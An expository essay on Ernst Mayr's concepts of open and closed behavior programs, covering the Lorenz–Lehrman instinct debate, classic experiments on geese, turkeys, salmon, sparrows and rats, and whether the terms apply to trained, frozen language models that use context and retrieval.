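# Mayr's open and closed behavior programs, and whether deployed AI systems have them

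## Instinct, learning and trained models: the background

Animals do some things correctly on the first attempt and others only after experience. When behavior depends on experience, biologists have long asked what the animal inherited and what experience added. Ernst Mayr (1904–2005), a German-born American evolutionary biologist, answered in terms of programs, or sets of instructions that control behavior. In a closed program, inherited genes specify all the instructions. An open program has evolved to let the animal add information during its life.

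The same question arises for language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and software agents. A company trains such a model on an enormous amount of text and releases it, usually with its internal settings fixed. Yet the released model can still use a fact that a user told it a minute ago. Whether this makes its behavior open in Mayr's sense is less obvious than it looks, and nobody seems to have worked through the question in print. Mayr developed his terms for animals after a long argument about instinct, which helps explain why he needed two kinds of program.

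### Genes, learning and a gosling

An organism's genotype is the set of genes that it inherits. Its phenotype is the body, physiology and behavior that it develops. Development also depends on oxygen, food, warmth and much else, so no behavior comes from genes alone. An instinct, in the broad older sense, is a behavior or urge that members of a species have without learning it. Conditioning is learning by association. An animal comes to respond to a signal that has regularly preceded something like food or pain, or it repeats an act that has led to a reward.

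Imprinting is fast, lasting learning of a particular object or cue during a limited period of life. The standard example is the greylag goose, described in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965) by Konrad Lorenz (1903–1989), an Austrian zoologist and one of the founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behavior. A newly hatched gosling makes a distress call and reacts to any object that answers with rhythmical sounds, over a wide range of pitch. When it leaves the nest, it follows whatever answered, whether a goose, a person or a dummy. At this stage it can tell its mother from a man, but it will still follow any other goose. A few days later it follows only its mother, and it prefers her distant call to the same call from a much nearer goose with goslings of the same age. The attachment lasts, at least in the sense that the gosling follows no substitute as strongly.

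The gosling learns something oddly general. One that has imprinted on humans refuses to follow a goose, but Lorenz found that it did not distinguish between a slender young girl and a big old man with a beard. The effects can last into adulthood. *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks* (Vicedo, 2009) recounts that ducks that had imprinted on Lorenz later tried to mate with him or other people, and took no sexual interest in other ducks.

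The gosling inherits a distress call, a readiness to follow, a rough specification of what to follow (something that answers its call) and a timetable for learning. It learns from experience what to treat as its parent. Lorenz's 1935 account, as Vicedo summarizes it, describes a gap in the bird's instinctive equipment that the first suitable object fills. After that, the bird does not imprint on anything else.

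### Lorenz's two components

When Lorenz began publishing, the concept of instinct was out of favor in American psychology. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dates the reaction to the 1920s. Critics complained that theorists could postulate a new instinct whenever they needed one. Behaviorism, which explained behavior mechanistically and by experiment, seemed to offer a better approach. Zing-Yang Kuo, one of the most radical behaviorists, argued that calling a behavior instinctive only postpones the question of how the animal came to have it.

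Lorenz revived the concept of instinct in a stricter form than almost anyone before him had held. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, shows that most animal psychologists of the day already separated innate from learned behavior, but they also assumed that practice and experience refine an instinct. But Lorenz thought an instinct was a small, fixed movement, such as the jerk of neck and beak with which a bird catches an insect, and that experience could not alter it.

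Lorenz explained the flexibility of behavior as a whole by proposing that a long stretch of it contains rigid innate pieces and learned pieces, one after another, and that only the learned pieces are flexible. He called this intercalation. In his view, an innate movement that improved as the animal grew was not evidence of learning, because the movement might be maturing as a growing organ does. He also denied that instincts gradually evolve into flexible behavior. He thought that a lineage loses an instinctive piece and something with a different origin replaces it.

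Brigandt traces much of this to Lorenz's training as a comparative anatomist, which inclined him to treat a behavior as he would a bone. Brigandt also notes that Lorenz settled on the main idea before he had read much of the literature it contradicted. Lorenz did have evidence for the idea. Captive birds sometimes go through all the motions of catching an insect when no insect is present, which is hard to explain if the bird's grasp of a goal produces the movement.

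Ethologists also relied on the deprivation experiment, in which they reared an animal without the relevant experience and then checked whether the behavior appeared. Some of the best support for intercalation came from a later deprivation experiment by Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, which Lorenz reported in 1965. Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared laboratory rats with no solid objects to handle, and removed their tails because he had seen that rats will use a tail as a substitute for nesting material. When he gave them suitable material, they at once ran out, grabbed it, carried it back, heaped it in a circle and patted the inner wall smooth. Slow-motion film showed no difference between their movements and those of experienced rats.

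But inexperienced rats made the movements in the wrong order. With two or three paper strips lying flat on the floor, they would often make the heaping or patting movement in the air, an inch or so above the paper. Experienced rats never do this; they wait until the heap is high enough. The rats could make the movements without practice but had to learn when to use them.

Lorenz was fairly careful about what such an experiment can establish. An experimenter can't remove all of an animal's experience, and Lorenz thought it was enough to withhold one particular piece of information. Male sticklebacks, for example, are small fish that have red bellies and fight their rivals. Lorenz concluded that if a male that has never seen a rival attacks a dummy with a red underside, using the fighting movements of its species, then the information about rivals is innate. The fish needed oxygen, food and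 light to grow up, but it could not have learned the color of a rival from any of them.

A fish's failure to attack proves much less. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, quotes Lorenz's warning that the experimenter may have withheld something the fish needs for normal development, or may have failed to stage the situation that triggers the attack. Lorenz thought a positive result can also mislead, because the fish may inherit only "red" and learn "below" very quickly the first time it meets a dummy.

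### Lehrman's objections

In 1953, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published "A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior", in which he argued that the deprivation experiment could not show that a behavior was innate. An animal raised alone still has its own body, its own movements and whatever reached it in the egg or the womb. If the behavior appears anyway, the experimenter may conclude that the missing experience was unnecessary. Calling the behavior innate also implies that no other experience mattered, which the experiment did not test.

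Lehrman based this on a different picture of development. He argued that genes and surroundings interact at every stage, in so many ways that no single pattern of interaction marks off the behaviors that evolution has shaped. He also accepted, in a later statement quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that natural selection favors genomes that guide development toward well-adapted animals in a normal environment. But the route from egg to adult is indirect, and some of it may depend on experience. On this view, calling a behavior "innate" does harm because it stops research where the study of development should begin.

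The two camps met in Paris in 1954. Lorenz described flies that hatch without a head and still make head-cleaning movements where the head should have been, and he asked what evidence his critics would accept. Lehrman took up a similar case, the young bearded tit, which performs a display before it has grown the feathers that the display shows off. He agreed that nobody could claim the bird must learn this, but not that the movement therefore comes ready-made from a center in the brain, since nobody had yet studied the muscles and nerves involved. Lorenz was pointing to a finished behavior while Lehrman was asking how it had developed, so neither really answered the other.

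On the logic of the experiment Lehrman seems plainly right, and Niko Tinbergen, the other main founder of ethology, came to agree with him. By 1963 Tinbergen thought that one could state the result of a deprivation experiment correctly only in the negative, by naming the part of the environment that had turned out not to matter. He called the use of "innate" for behaviors "heuristically harmful", that is, bad for research. The mood of the years between is audible in a title that Verplanck (1955) gave to a paper in a psychology journal: *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*

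Senchuk later supported the logical point with an invented case. Suppose red spots form on the inside of an eggshell only when the outside temperature is within a certain range, and the chick learns in the egg to peck at them. Suppose the same temperatures also bring out the small red creatures its species eats. Researchers who tested the newly hatched chick would classify its pecking as innate, even though the chick had learned it, partly from the outside world. No known bird does this. But if the deprivation experiment is the only way to detect learned behavior, nobody can say how often it leads researchers to mistake learned behavior for innate behavior.

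### Lorenz's reply of 1965

In his fullest answer, Lorenz applied the label "innate" to information instead of behaviors. An animal that fits its surroundings carries, in a sense, information about them. Lorenz thought this information could come only from the animal's own experience or from natural selection among its ancestors, and that biologists had a duty to trace each point of fit to one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with calluses. The calluses on a woman's palms reflect what has rubbed against her skin. An ostrich hatches with calluses already in place where its legs will bear pressure, so they must come from natural selection rather than its own experience.

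Lorenz then applied the same reasoning to learning, which is the part of his argument that matters most for Mayr. He thought both camps had overlooked the fact that learning usually benefits the animal. Most of the countless ways to alter a behavior would be useless or harmful, so a random change would almost never help. Something must therefore determine which acts an animal repeats and which it drops, in a way that favors survival. That mechanism must have evolved, because if it were learned, we would have to explain in turn why that learning was beneficial.

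Turkeys show how one inherited cue can determine what else an animal learns. An inexperienced hen treats anything that moves in her nest as an enemy unless it makes the call of a turkey chick. Lorenz cites experiments in which Wolfgang and Margret Schleidt found that deaf hens kill all their chicks just after they hatch, while a hen that can hear will mother a stuffed animal with a loudspeaker inside playing the call. After a few hours with real chicks, the hearing hen has learned their other features and will brood them even when they are silent.

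In other cases the animal may inherit something closer to a procedure. The physiologist Curt Richter gave rats their food as separate components, with even the proteins split into amino acids, and the rats put together a balanced diet. Rats had presumably never met food in this form, so they can hardly have inherited the ability to recognize each ingredient. Lorenz guessed that a rat eats a little of anything new and remembers how it felt afterwards, though he described this idea as untested.

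The argument began as a joke at Lehrman's expense. Lehrman had discussed the possibility that a chick embryo's heartbeat moves its head and so helps teach it to peck. Lorenz answered that this would require an "innate schoolmarm". Pecking suits a world the embryo has not yet encountered, so anything in the egg that teaches pecking must have evolved for that purpose. By his own account, he then saw that the joke also applied to ethologists, including himself. They had used "learning" to cover whatever remained after they had described the instincts, and had never asked why learning produces adapted behavior. He credited Lehrman's critique with leading him, somewhat indirectly, to this realization. He redefined the innate as what must exist before any individual learning for learning to be possible.

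That is a considerable shift from the 1930s, but a disagreement remained. Tinbergen and many other ethologists now thought that practically every behavior owes its fit to both inheritance and learning, in varying mixtures. Lorenz called this unfounded. He held that all learning needs an inherited mechanism, but that not every inherited mechanism includes learning, and that learning would ruin some of them. His example was the strike of the praying mantis, which depends on a system of feedback too exact to withstand such changes. Where learning does occur, he expected it to affect only one particular link in the chain. The rats and the turkeys fit that description well, but Lorenz chose those examples, and a handful of cases cannot show how common the pattern is.

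The schoolmarm argument is stronger because it does not depend on any deprivation experiment. It shows that useful learning needs a basis that the individual did not learn. Lorenz, writing in the 1960s, assumed that this basis must lie in the genes, but the argument does not show that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A water flea that detects predators grows defensive armor, and her offspring grow it too, even if they never detect a predator. The offspring's armor is innate by Lorenz's definition, although the information behind it is only a generation old and did not come from a genetic change.

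Mayr was close to both sides. In 1972 he wrote to Lorenz that he was personally very fond of Lehrman and thought his work excellent, though he did not count it as ethology. His open program keeps Lorenz's inherited basis and gives experience a place within it. It also assumes that genes contain instructions, which Lehrman would not have accepted and later critics attacked directly.

### How a language model is made and used

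A language model has no genes, and researchers disagree about whether anything in it corresponds to inheritance. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and a large model has many billions of them.

Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, determines most of what the weights contain. A training program gives the network stretches of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the piece that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can produce grammatical prose, state facts and write working software, although no engineer wrote rules for any of this.

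Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, often by strengthening the tendencies behind answers that scored well. Customers can also use it to adapt a model to their own work.

A developer then normally releases a frozen model, one whose weights do not change while it is in use. The same weights can serve millions of people, but the context differs from one conversation to the next. The context is the text and other input that the model can use while producing its current output. It may include the user's question, the conversation so far, instructions from the developer and whole documents. A few worked examples in the context can change how the model handles the next case, an effect that researchers call in-context learning.

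Retrieval fetches stored text from outside the model and places it in the context. The store might be a company's files, the web, or a persistent memory in which the system keeps notes from earlier sessions.

Suppose an airline changes its baggage rules after its chatbot's model has been trained. The airline could fine-tune the model on the new rules, paste them into the context at the start of every conversation, or keep them in a database and have the system retrieve the right paragraph when a passenger asks. The passenger may well read the same correct answer in all three cases, but only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. With pasting, the model has the rules only while they stay in the context. With retrieval, the lasting copy is in a database that the airline can edit without changing the model.

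## Mayr's two kinds of program, 1961 to 2004

In February 1961 Mayr lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an old puzzle about teleology, the philosophical term for explanation by goals. A future event cannot cause a present one, yet it seems natural to say that a warbler flies south to avoid starving, even though it leaves before its food runs out. Many scientists distrusted teleology because earlier thinkers had attributed the goals of living things to a vital force or a divine plan.

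Mayr answered that the warbler carries a program. He published the lecture that November and was still revising the idea in a book of 2004, the year before he died. The distinction between open and closed programs began as a detail of his answer.

### The behavior computer

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, located the program in the fertilized egg. The egg's DNA code controls the development of the nervous system, sense organs, hormones and the rest of the body, and Mayr called this code the program for the individual's "behavior computer". He argued that an animal's actions, so far as they rest on its genetic code, are no more or less purposive than those of a computer that responds suitably to its inputs. He counted a programmed computer as an "individual" in the same broad sense as a bird. He also counted a breeding pair of birds as one individual, since their combined actions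 follow what amounts to a single program.

Mayr wanted a word for such behavior that didn't suggest a cosmic plan. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced "teleonomic" in 1958, and *Teleonomy*, a history of the term, describes Mayr as perhaps the first biologist to adopt it. Mayr narrowed it to systems that operate on the basis of a program. This excluded evolution itself, because natural selection produces programs but, in Mayr's view, follows none and has no goal.

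Mayr's warbler was a real bird that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of August 25. He listed four causes for its departure. The proximate causes were that the days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate and that a cold air mass had arrived that night. The ultimate causes were the lack of insects in winter and the inherited constitution that makes a warbler respond to such cues, while the screech owl nesting next to it stays put. Proximate causes concern how one animal's program runs, and ultimate causes concern how the program came to exist. Mayr thought biologists had often quarreled about "the cause" of something because one meant the proximate cause and the other meant the ultimate cause. The dispute between Lorenz and Lehrman fits that description fairly well.

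Mayr used the word "open" in the same paper, in quotation marks. He warned that genetic programming is only partly rigid, citing learning, memory, regeneration, and changes in bodily structure that do not come from the genes. At this point, then, openness was not only about behavior. He added that an open program is still highly specific. The range of possible variation is part of the code, and the program determines what an animal can learn, at what stage of life, and how long the memory lasts.

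Mayr illustrated this with the cowbird and the gosling. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow or a warbler. Once it is independent, it seeks out other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one. The cowbird inherits a definite picture of its companions, whereas a gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire one by imprinting.

### Where the word came from

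Mayr and the French molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod all described a program in the genome in 1961. In June, Jacob and Monod published a long review of how bacteria control the making of proteins. They concluded that the genome contains blueprints for proteins, a "co-ordinated program" for making them, and the means of controlling the program's execution. Mayr used "program" for an individual's whole DNA code, while Jacob and Monod used it for only one part of the genome.

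Peluffo (2015), in *The “Genetic Program”*, investigated whether the two sides had the idea independently. Neither article cites the other, and neither contains the phrase "genetic program". A 1965 collection published Mayr's lecture again, almost unchanged except that "program" replaced "code" in several places. If the later text is a faithful transcript, Mayr used the phrase in February 1961, some months before Jacob and Monod's article was published. But he may have updated his wording, because by 1965 "genetic code" was coming to mean the rules by which cells translate DNA into protein. Peluffo found no record that settles the question.

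Peluffo also found no proof that the men had met. Monod lectured in 1958 at Harvard, where Mayr worked, and they had friends in common, including James Watson and the physicist turned biologist Max Delbrück. Peluffo suspects that the metaphor was already circulating. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written in 1944 of a "code-script" in the chromosomes that holds the pattern of an individual's whole development. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes it seem less likely that the metaphor was invented twice, completely independently. Mayr did not settle the question when he wrote to Jacob in 1991. He said he wished someone would write a better history of the concept, as if he had played no part in it.

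The word "program" can mean a set of instructions for a computer or a schedule, as for a conference. The historian Michel Morange has suggested that Jacob and Monod may have meant a schedule. Mayr clearly meant a computer program, and from then on he had to decide how far the comparison with computers held.

### What makes a program closed or open

Mayr later cited a 1964 paper, "The Evolution of Living Systems", as his source for the term "closed program". In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he defined a closed program as one in which "complete instructions are laid down in the DNA of the genotype". An open program is "constituted in such a way that additional information can be incorporated during lifetime", through learning, conditioning or other experience.

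"Complete" means that experience does not have to supply any of the instructions, though genes never produce behavior unaided. A closed program can still respond to the world. Mayr regarded the blink of an eye at an approaching object as programmed behavior. The animal has to detect the object, but detecting it does not change the instructions for blinking.

The phrase "constituted in such a way" means that a program is open because of how it is built. A blow to the head may also change an animal's behavior permanently, but the animal's program was not built to be changed that way. "Additional" implies that experience adds to something already there. "Can be" makes openness a capacity, so a gosling that hatched alone and never met anything to follow would still have an open program, even though it lacked the information about what to follow.

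"Incorporated" is harder to define. A blink uses information about the object and is then over, whereas the information a gosling takes in about its mother goes on controlling whom it follows. But these definitions don't specify a minimum time for which the information must last, or where it must end up. In 1961 Mayr had listed the duration of a memory among the things that the program itself specifies, so a brief memory does not seem to disqualify a program from being open. These omissions matter little for geese, but they do matter for a machine that keeps information only for the length of a conversation or stores it in a file outside itself.

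Mayr thought that most instinctive behavior in insects and lower invertebrates runs on closed programs, and that most behavior in higher animals runs on open ones. He saw exceptions even among invertebrates. A solitary wasp learns where its nest is, and other species learn which food is suitable or which animals are dangerous. He wrote that ethologists had long known about open programs but had not given them a special name. His example was the gosling, and his account of it is very close to Lorenz's idea of a gap that experience fills.

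### The predictions of 1974

In his 1961 paper, Mayr wrote that rigid reactions help an animal respond correctly and at once to food, enemies and mates, while learning helps it improve with practice. He did not work out when one advantage outweighs the other. He turned to the evolution of the two kinds of program in Mayr (1974), *Behavior programs and evolutionary strategies*, which opens with an eighteenth-century dispute about instinct. The French philosopher Condillac insisted in 1755 that animals learn from experience and act with insight. Hermann Samuel Reimarus replied in 1760 with examples of how much useful behavior is present from birth. If selection can produce both kinds of program, both men could be right about different behavior, and the question is why selection favors one kind in a given case.

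Mayr expected a long life to favor open programs. An animal that lives for a few weeks has little time to learn or to use what it has learned. It may have only one chance to mate, so it needs the right response ready in advance. A longer-lived animal has many chances to make up for early mistakes.

Parental care should have a similar effect. A hatchling without parents must feed itself and avoid enemies from the start, and a failed experiment may kill it. When parents guard and feed their young, mistakes are less dangerous, and the young can also learn from their parents. However, long life and long care often occur in the same species, so simply comparing species cannot easily separate their effects. The cause could also run the other way, since young with much to learn would benefit from longer care.

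The third prediction is that signals such as courtship displays should tend to have closed programs, while behavior directed at food or habitat should tend to have open ones. A courtship display works only if the receiver recognizes it. A male that improvised might fail to attract a female, or might attract one of another species, so selection should keep both the signal and the response to it in a standard form, which a closed program does well. Finding food or habitat doesn't depend on a receiver. Conditions change from place to place and from year to year, and an animal that can adjust may find food that a rigid one would miss, or even move into a new habitat. Mayr cited studies of both kinds of behavior, including one on the strutting display of male sage grouse and another on how a new food habit spread through a troop of Japanese monkeys.

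Later biologists who use his terms have stressed reliability. *Linking appraisal to behavioral flexibility in animals*, a paper on stress research, says that in closed programs, selection has fixed a response because it dependably suits a particular stimulus. It contrasts these with open programs, which let an animal adjust faster than its genes can evolve. Reliability also helps explain the difference between the cowbird and the gosling. The first thing a wild gosling follows is nearly always its mother, so learning is safe. A cowbird that learned which birds to join in the same way would usually end up with the wrong species.

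But goslings learn to recognize their own kind, even though this surely depends on signals. The predictions are therefore best read as claims about what selection tends to favor, and experimenters still had to find out how strong those tendencies are.

### A program in the turkey's nervous system

A definition that places a program's instructions in DNA omits what directly controls an animal's movements, so Mayr added the somatic program, from the Greek word for body. When a male turkey displays to a hen, a program in his central nervous system, rather than the DNA in his cells, directly controls his movements. The genetic program guided the construction of that neural program during development, but by the time he displays, the neural program runs independently.

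This is a sensible correction to the "behavior computer" of 1961, where the DNA code itself was the program for behavior. It also shows that a program can be closed in origin and still operate from outside the genes. The nervous system controls both the turkey's display and the gosling's behavior. Experience has supplied part of what the gosling's nervous system uses, but it need not have added any instruction to the turkey's.

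Mayr then broadened the term considerably, calling each stage of an embryo's development a somatic program for the next. For instance, the embryos of land vertebrates form gill arches, and he thought selection had kept these because later development depends on them. He even suggested that the body's adapted features in general might count as somatic programs, since they carry out programmed activities. This would make almost any useful part of an animal a program, so the term would be much less informative than it was for the turkey.

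### Why the origin of a program does not matter

By 1992 Mayr defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. He described a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program has to be material and has to exist before the process starts. This was how he solved the puzzle of the warbler, since the goal that guides the bird is already in its program when it takes off, rather than in the future.

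Neither requirement concerns how the program arose. But the philosopher David Hull had called Mayr's definition historical, and Mayr objected in an essay in his 1988 book, *Toward a New Philosophy of Biology*. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), a set of extracts copied out for an email discussion group, includes the reply. Mayr argued that to analyze how a goal-directed process works, it is enough to know that a program exists and causes the process to have its goal. The process would be teleonomic whether the program arose through gradual selection, a single lucky mutation, or an individual's own learning.

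Acquired information can be part of a program because it can exist before the behavior it guides. On its third day, a gosling already has a record of its mother before it starts following her, and that record guides the following just as an inherited picture guides the cowbird. If only inherited information could belong to a program, an open program would stop being a program once experience filled it in.

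Mayr was not consistent about this. In the same passages he wrote that "Each particular program is the result of natural selection", which is hardly true of one goose's memory of its mother. Selection can explain why goslings imprint, but not why one gosling imprinted on Konrad Lorenz. Mayr's sentence makes sense if it refers only to the inherited part of a program.

Mayr also insisted that predictable behavior does not prove the presence of a program. Eve-Marie Engels, a German philosopher, had objected that a falling stone is as predictable as a programmed animal. Mayr replied that when a stone falls in the mountains and kills a passerby, nobody would say that a program directed it to kill. Gravity acts the same way on every stone, whereas a program contains specific instructions.

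### Loaded dice and computers

In 1961 Mayr considered a programmed computer as purposive as a bird. In a 1974 paper on teleonomy, he proposed extending the word "teleonomic" to human artifacts that someone has fixed to produce a wanted result, such as loaded dice. Critics objected, and by 1992 he had changed his mind. He now wrote that human artifacts are "only analogs", because "Truly teleonomic activities depend on the possession of a program."

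Two pages later, however, Mayr claimed a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theory and the genetic and somatic programs of biology. If the equivalence is strict, a computer running a program has what teleonomic activity requires, and it is hard to see why the computer should be only an analog.

The two statements are consistent if "artifacts" means things like loaded dice. A loaded die contains no instructions. It tends to land a certain way because one side is heavier and gravity acts on it, as it did on the stone. Mayr's stated reason for the change excludes the die but not the computer, although his wording covers human artifacts in general.

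Perhaps Mayr thought that a machine's goals belong to the people who use it. In the 1988 book he pointed out that a person sets the thermostat and a naval officer releases the torpedo, but he used those examples to argue that feedback only helps a system reach its goal and does not give it one. Who put a goal into a system is also a question about origin, which he had ruled out as irrelevant. So the 1992 paper is consistent only on the narrow reading, and Mayr probably worded the sentence about artifacts too broadly.

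### The revisions of 2004

In *What Makes Biology Unique*, Mayr (2004) reused most of the 1992 text but changed some key words. The "strict equivalence" became "a great deal of equivalence". A teleonomic process now owes its goal-directedness to an "evolved program", and truly teleonomic activity requires a "genetic program". A computer has neither, so what it does cannot be teleonomic under these definitions. It may still have a program of some kind, because Mayr kept the sentence saying that origin is irrelevant to the definition of a program.

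This removes the conflict over artifacts, but requiring a program to have evolved makes the definition historical, as Hull had said it was. Mayr also reversed a related sentence, writing in 1992 that the term "teleonomic" deals strictly with proximate causes and in 2004 that it deals strictly with ultimate causes.

Whether a language model can have a program in Mayr's full sense depends on which text is used. By his 1992 reasoning, a trained network can contain such a program if its weights amount to instructions, because the weights exist in physical form before the model produces an answer and it does not matter that they came from training rather than evolution. The 2004 chapter adds the word "evolved". Since Mayr introduced open and closed programs as kinds of teleonomic program, "open" can apply to a language model under that wording only by analogy. The earlier position seems better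 argued, because Mayr had given reasons for ignoring a program's origin and does not answer them in the later chapter.

The 2004 book is also looser about the somatic program. It reprints the 1992 turkey passage but changes the genetic program's "control" of development to "partial control". It then describes a program as somatic when information acquired during life supplements the genetic instructions. This fits the turkey example poorly, because the bird's display program was supposed to be somatic because of where it operates, whether or not the bird had learned anything.

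Mayr also changed his treatment of planning. In 1992 he had left purposive behavior out of the discussion to avoid disputes about intention and consciousness, but research on animals convinced him that this had been a mistake. Jays bury acorns and pine seeds in the fall, remember the places remarkably well, and dig the food up at the end of winter, when little else is left. Lionesses may split into two groups so that one can cut off the prey's escape. Mayr now put such behavior in its own category, separate from teleonomic processes. But a jay's memory of where it buried an acorn looks exactly like information added to an open program, so it is unclear why caching should belong in a different category from imprinting.

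In 2004 Mayr described the instinctive programs of insects and lower invertebrates as "largely" closed, whereas in 1992 he had seemed to treat them as completely closed. Of his revisions, this small one matters most for the original distinction. He had always admitted that biologists cannot read a behavior program directly and must infer it from what the animal does. Calling a program closed therefore requires evidence that experience adds nothing to it, which no deprivation experiment can fully supply. He also wrote in 2004 that the kinds of program have no sharp boundaries between them, and that biologists did not yet know how much new information a supposedly closed program could take in.

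## What animals can learn, and when learning evolves: experiments from the 1950s on

From the 1950s on, experimenters tested which information an open program can take in. They removed a cue, replaced it with an artificial one, or offered several cues together and checked which the animal used later. The animals learned much more selectively than many psychologists of the time expected.

### A hen that cannot hear her chicks

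The turkeys that Lorenz cited in 1965 have a nearly closed program. In that study, which the Schleidts and M. Magg published in 1960, hens that the researchers had deafened killed their own chicks.

The surgery might have upset the hens in some other way, since the organs of balance lie beside the organ of hearing. Schleidt (1961), in *Operative Entfernung des Gehörorganes ohne Schädigung angrenzender Labyrinthteile bei Putenküken*, described removing the hearing organ from 28 young turkeys without noticeable damage to their balance. The birds grew up and behaved normally in everything that did not involve hearing, except for one that pecked a little oddly at small grains. This doesn't rule out a specific side effect on mothering, but it makes general ill health an unlikely explanation.

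A deaf hen can still see her chicks, and hearing hens soon learn to recognize theirs without the call. Perhaps a deaf hen can't learn from what she sees until a call has identified it as a chick. Or perhaps she kills the chicks too quickly to learn anything about them. The experiment doesn't show which is true, though letting deaf hens watch chicks through glass for a day might. A hen's learning about chicks normally starts with a call that she recognizes without having learned it.

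### Salmon that return to a chemical

Coho salmon hatch in a stream, leave it for a lake or the sea, and come back to breed. Arthur Hasler, a zoologist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the young fish learn the smell of their stream and later follow it home. But an inherited preference for the local water could also bring them back. So in the 1970s Hasler, Allan Scholz and colleagues gave young salmon an artificial smell to learn.

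Researchers exposed some young salmon to a trace of morpholine, an industrial chemical, and others to phenethyl alcohol, which smells of roses. The exposure lasted about six weeks, around the time when young salmon become ready to migrate. The researchers then released the fish into Lake Michigan. About eighteen months later, they dripped morpholine into one stream and phenethyl alcohol into another. More than nine in ten of the exposed fish they caught were in the stream with the matching chemical.

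Salmon could not have inherited a preference for morpholine, because their ancestors never encountered it. The program is therefore open to a smell new to the species. The program is otherwise quite restrictive, and the fish follows a schedule it did not have to learn. The fish learns the smell at a particular stage of its life, remembers it for a year and a half without practice, and then swims toward the source when it is ready to breed.

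A closed program would do badly here because different populations of salmon breed in different streams, and an inherited preference for one stream would be useless to fish that had colonized another. But the stream where a salmon hatched is likely to be a good place for it to breed, because its parents bred there successfully.

### What a sparrow will copy

Birdsong gave researchers a finer measure of openness, because they can record a song and compare it note by note with the songs a young bird has heard. Some species need no song to copy. Peter Marler, an ethologist who spent much of his career on song learning, reported in *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn* (1999) that the eastern phoebe, a North American flycatcher, develops both of its song types normally when raised alone. He contrasted the phoebe with two kinds of sparrow.

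A song sparrow that grows up without hearing its own species sings a simpler, slower song than usual. If an experimenter plays it recordings of natural song during its sensitive period, the part of its youth when it can memorize a song, it later sings normally. A deaf bird's song has hardly any structure, so a sparrow also seems to need to hear itself sing.

So far this makes the phoebe's song innate and the song sparrow's learned. Marler had once used such labels, but comparing the song sparrow with the swamp sparrow, a close relative with a very different song, convinced him they were misleading. He and a colleague took eggs of both species from the wild, had canaries hatch them, and raised the ten young males by hand, each out of hearing of other sparrows. All ten sang abnormally, with fewer song types, fewer notes per song, and longer notes and pauses.

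However, the two species were still easy to tell apart. A wild song sparrow has ten to twelve song types and a wild swamp sparrow about three. Isolation cut both numbers roughly in half, so song sparrows still had about three times as many as swamp sparrows. The researchers measured twelve features of the songs, and the isolated birds of the two species differed in the same direction as wild birds on all twelve. The size of a sparrow's repertoire therefore depends heavily on what it hears, but the difference between the species persists in birds that have heard neither species' song. Marler thought it more useful to ask how such differences develop than to sort whole songs into learned and innate.

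A young sparrow also hears other species, so something must limit what it copies. In 1977 Marler and Susan Peters tested this by cutting up recordings of swamp sparrows and song sparrows and assembling the syllables into artificial songs with various rhythms. Young swamp sparrows copied only the swamp sparrow syllables, whatever the rhythm. The birds could presumably hear both kinds equally well, but they inherited a preference for certain sounds as models.

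That preference is less strict than experiments with recordings suggest. White-crowned sparrows learned little from tapes after they were about fifty days old, and they ignored the songs of other species. In 1984 Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich housed young white-crowned sparrows with live tutors. These birds learned songs after fifty days of age, and some learned the song of an unrelated finch. Social contact evidently affects what a young sparrow learns, so the earlier limits were partly due to the use of recordings. Any estimate of how open a program is may also partly reflect the conditions in which the animal was tested.

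### Rats, taste and illness

Rats are cautious eaters. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavored water from a tube. Each lick set off a flash of light and a click, so the rats experienced the taste, light and noise together. The researchers then made some of the rats ill and gave others an electric shock. Later they tested the rats' responses to the taste separately from their responses to the light and noise.

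The rats that had been ill avoided the taste but drank readily from the bright, noisy tube. The rats that had received shocks avoided that tube but accepted the taste. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without learning, treats this experiment as a founding result on predispositions for learning. It is convincing because each half serves as a control for the other. The shocked rats learned about the light and noise, so the sick rats must have been able to notice them, and the sick rats learned about the taste, so it was not too faint to learn about.

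How long a delay an animal can learn across also depends on what it is learning. In most experiments of the period, an animal learned to link two events only if they occurred within seconds of each other. But a rat that becomes ill can learn to avoid something it ate hours earlier, especially if the food was new. In 1967 James Smith and David Roll gave rats sweetened water, waited up to a day, and then made them ill with X-rays. The rats still developed an aversion to the water when the delay was twelve hours, but not when it was twenty-four.

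Marler recounts that reviewers were incredulous when Garcia tried to publish his findings. The theory of the day held that an animal could learn equally well about any stimulus it could perceive, and the delays seemed impossibly long. The usual explanation now is that food takes time to make an animal ill and that, in nature, a taste is a far better clue to the cause of an illness than a light or a sound. A 1971 study by Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues offers some support. It found that quail, which choose food largely by sight, readily learn to avoid blue water after an illness, while rats do not.

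### Marler's "instinct to learn"

A learning predisposition is an inherited bias in what an animal learns, when, and from which cues. Marler called this an "instinct to learn". The phrase sounds contradictory only to someone who assumes that instinct must produce rigid behavior, and Marler thought that assumption had done a lot of damage. Mayr had already held that an open program limits what an animal can learn. Marler went further, arguing that the more an animal's development depends on experience, "the greater is the burden on the genome".

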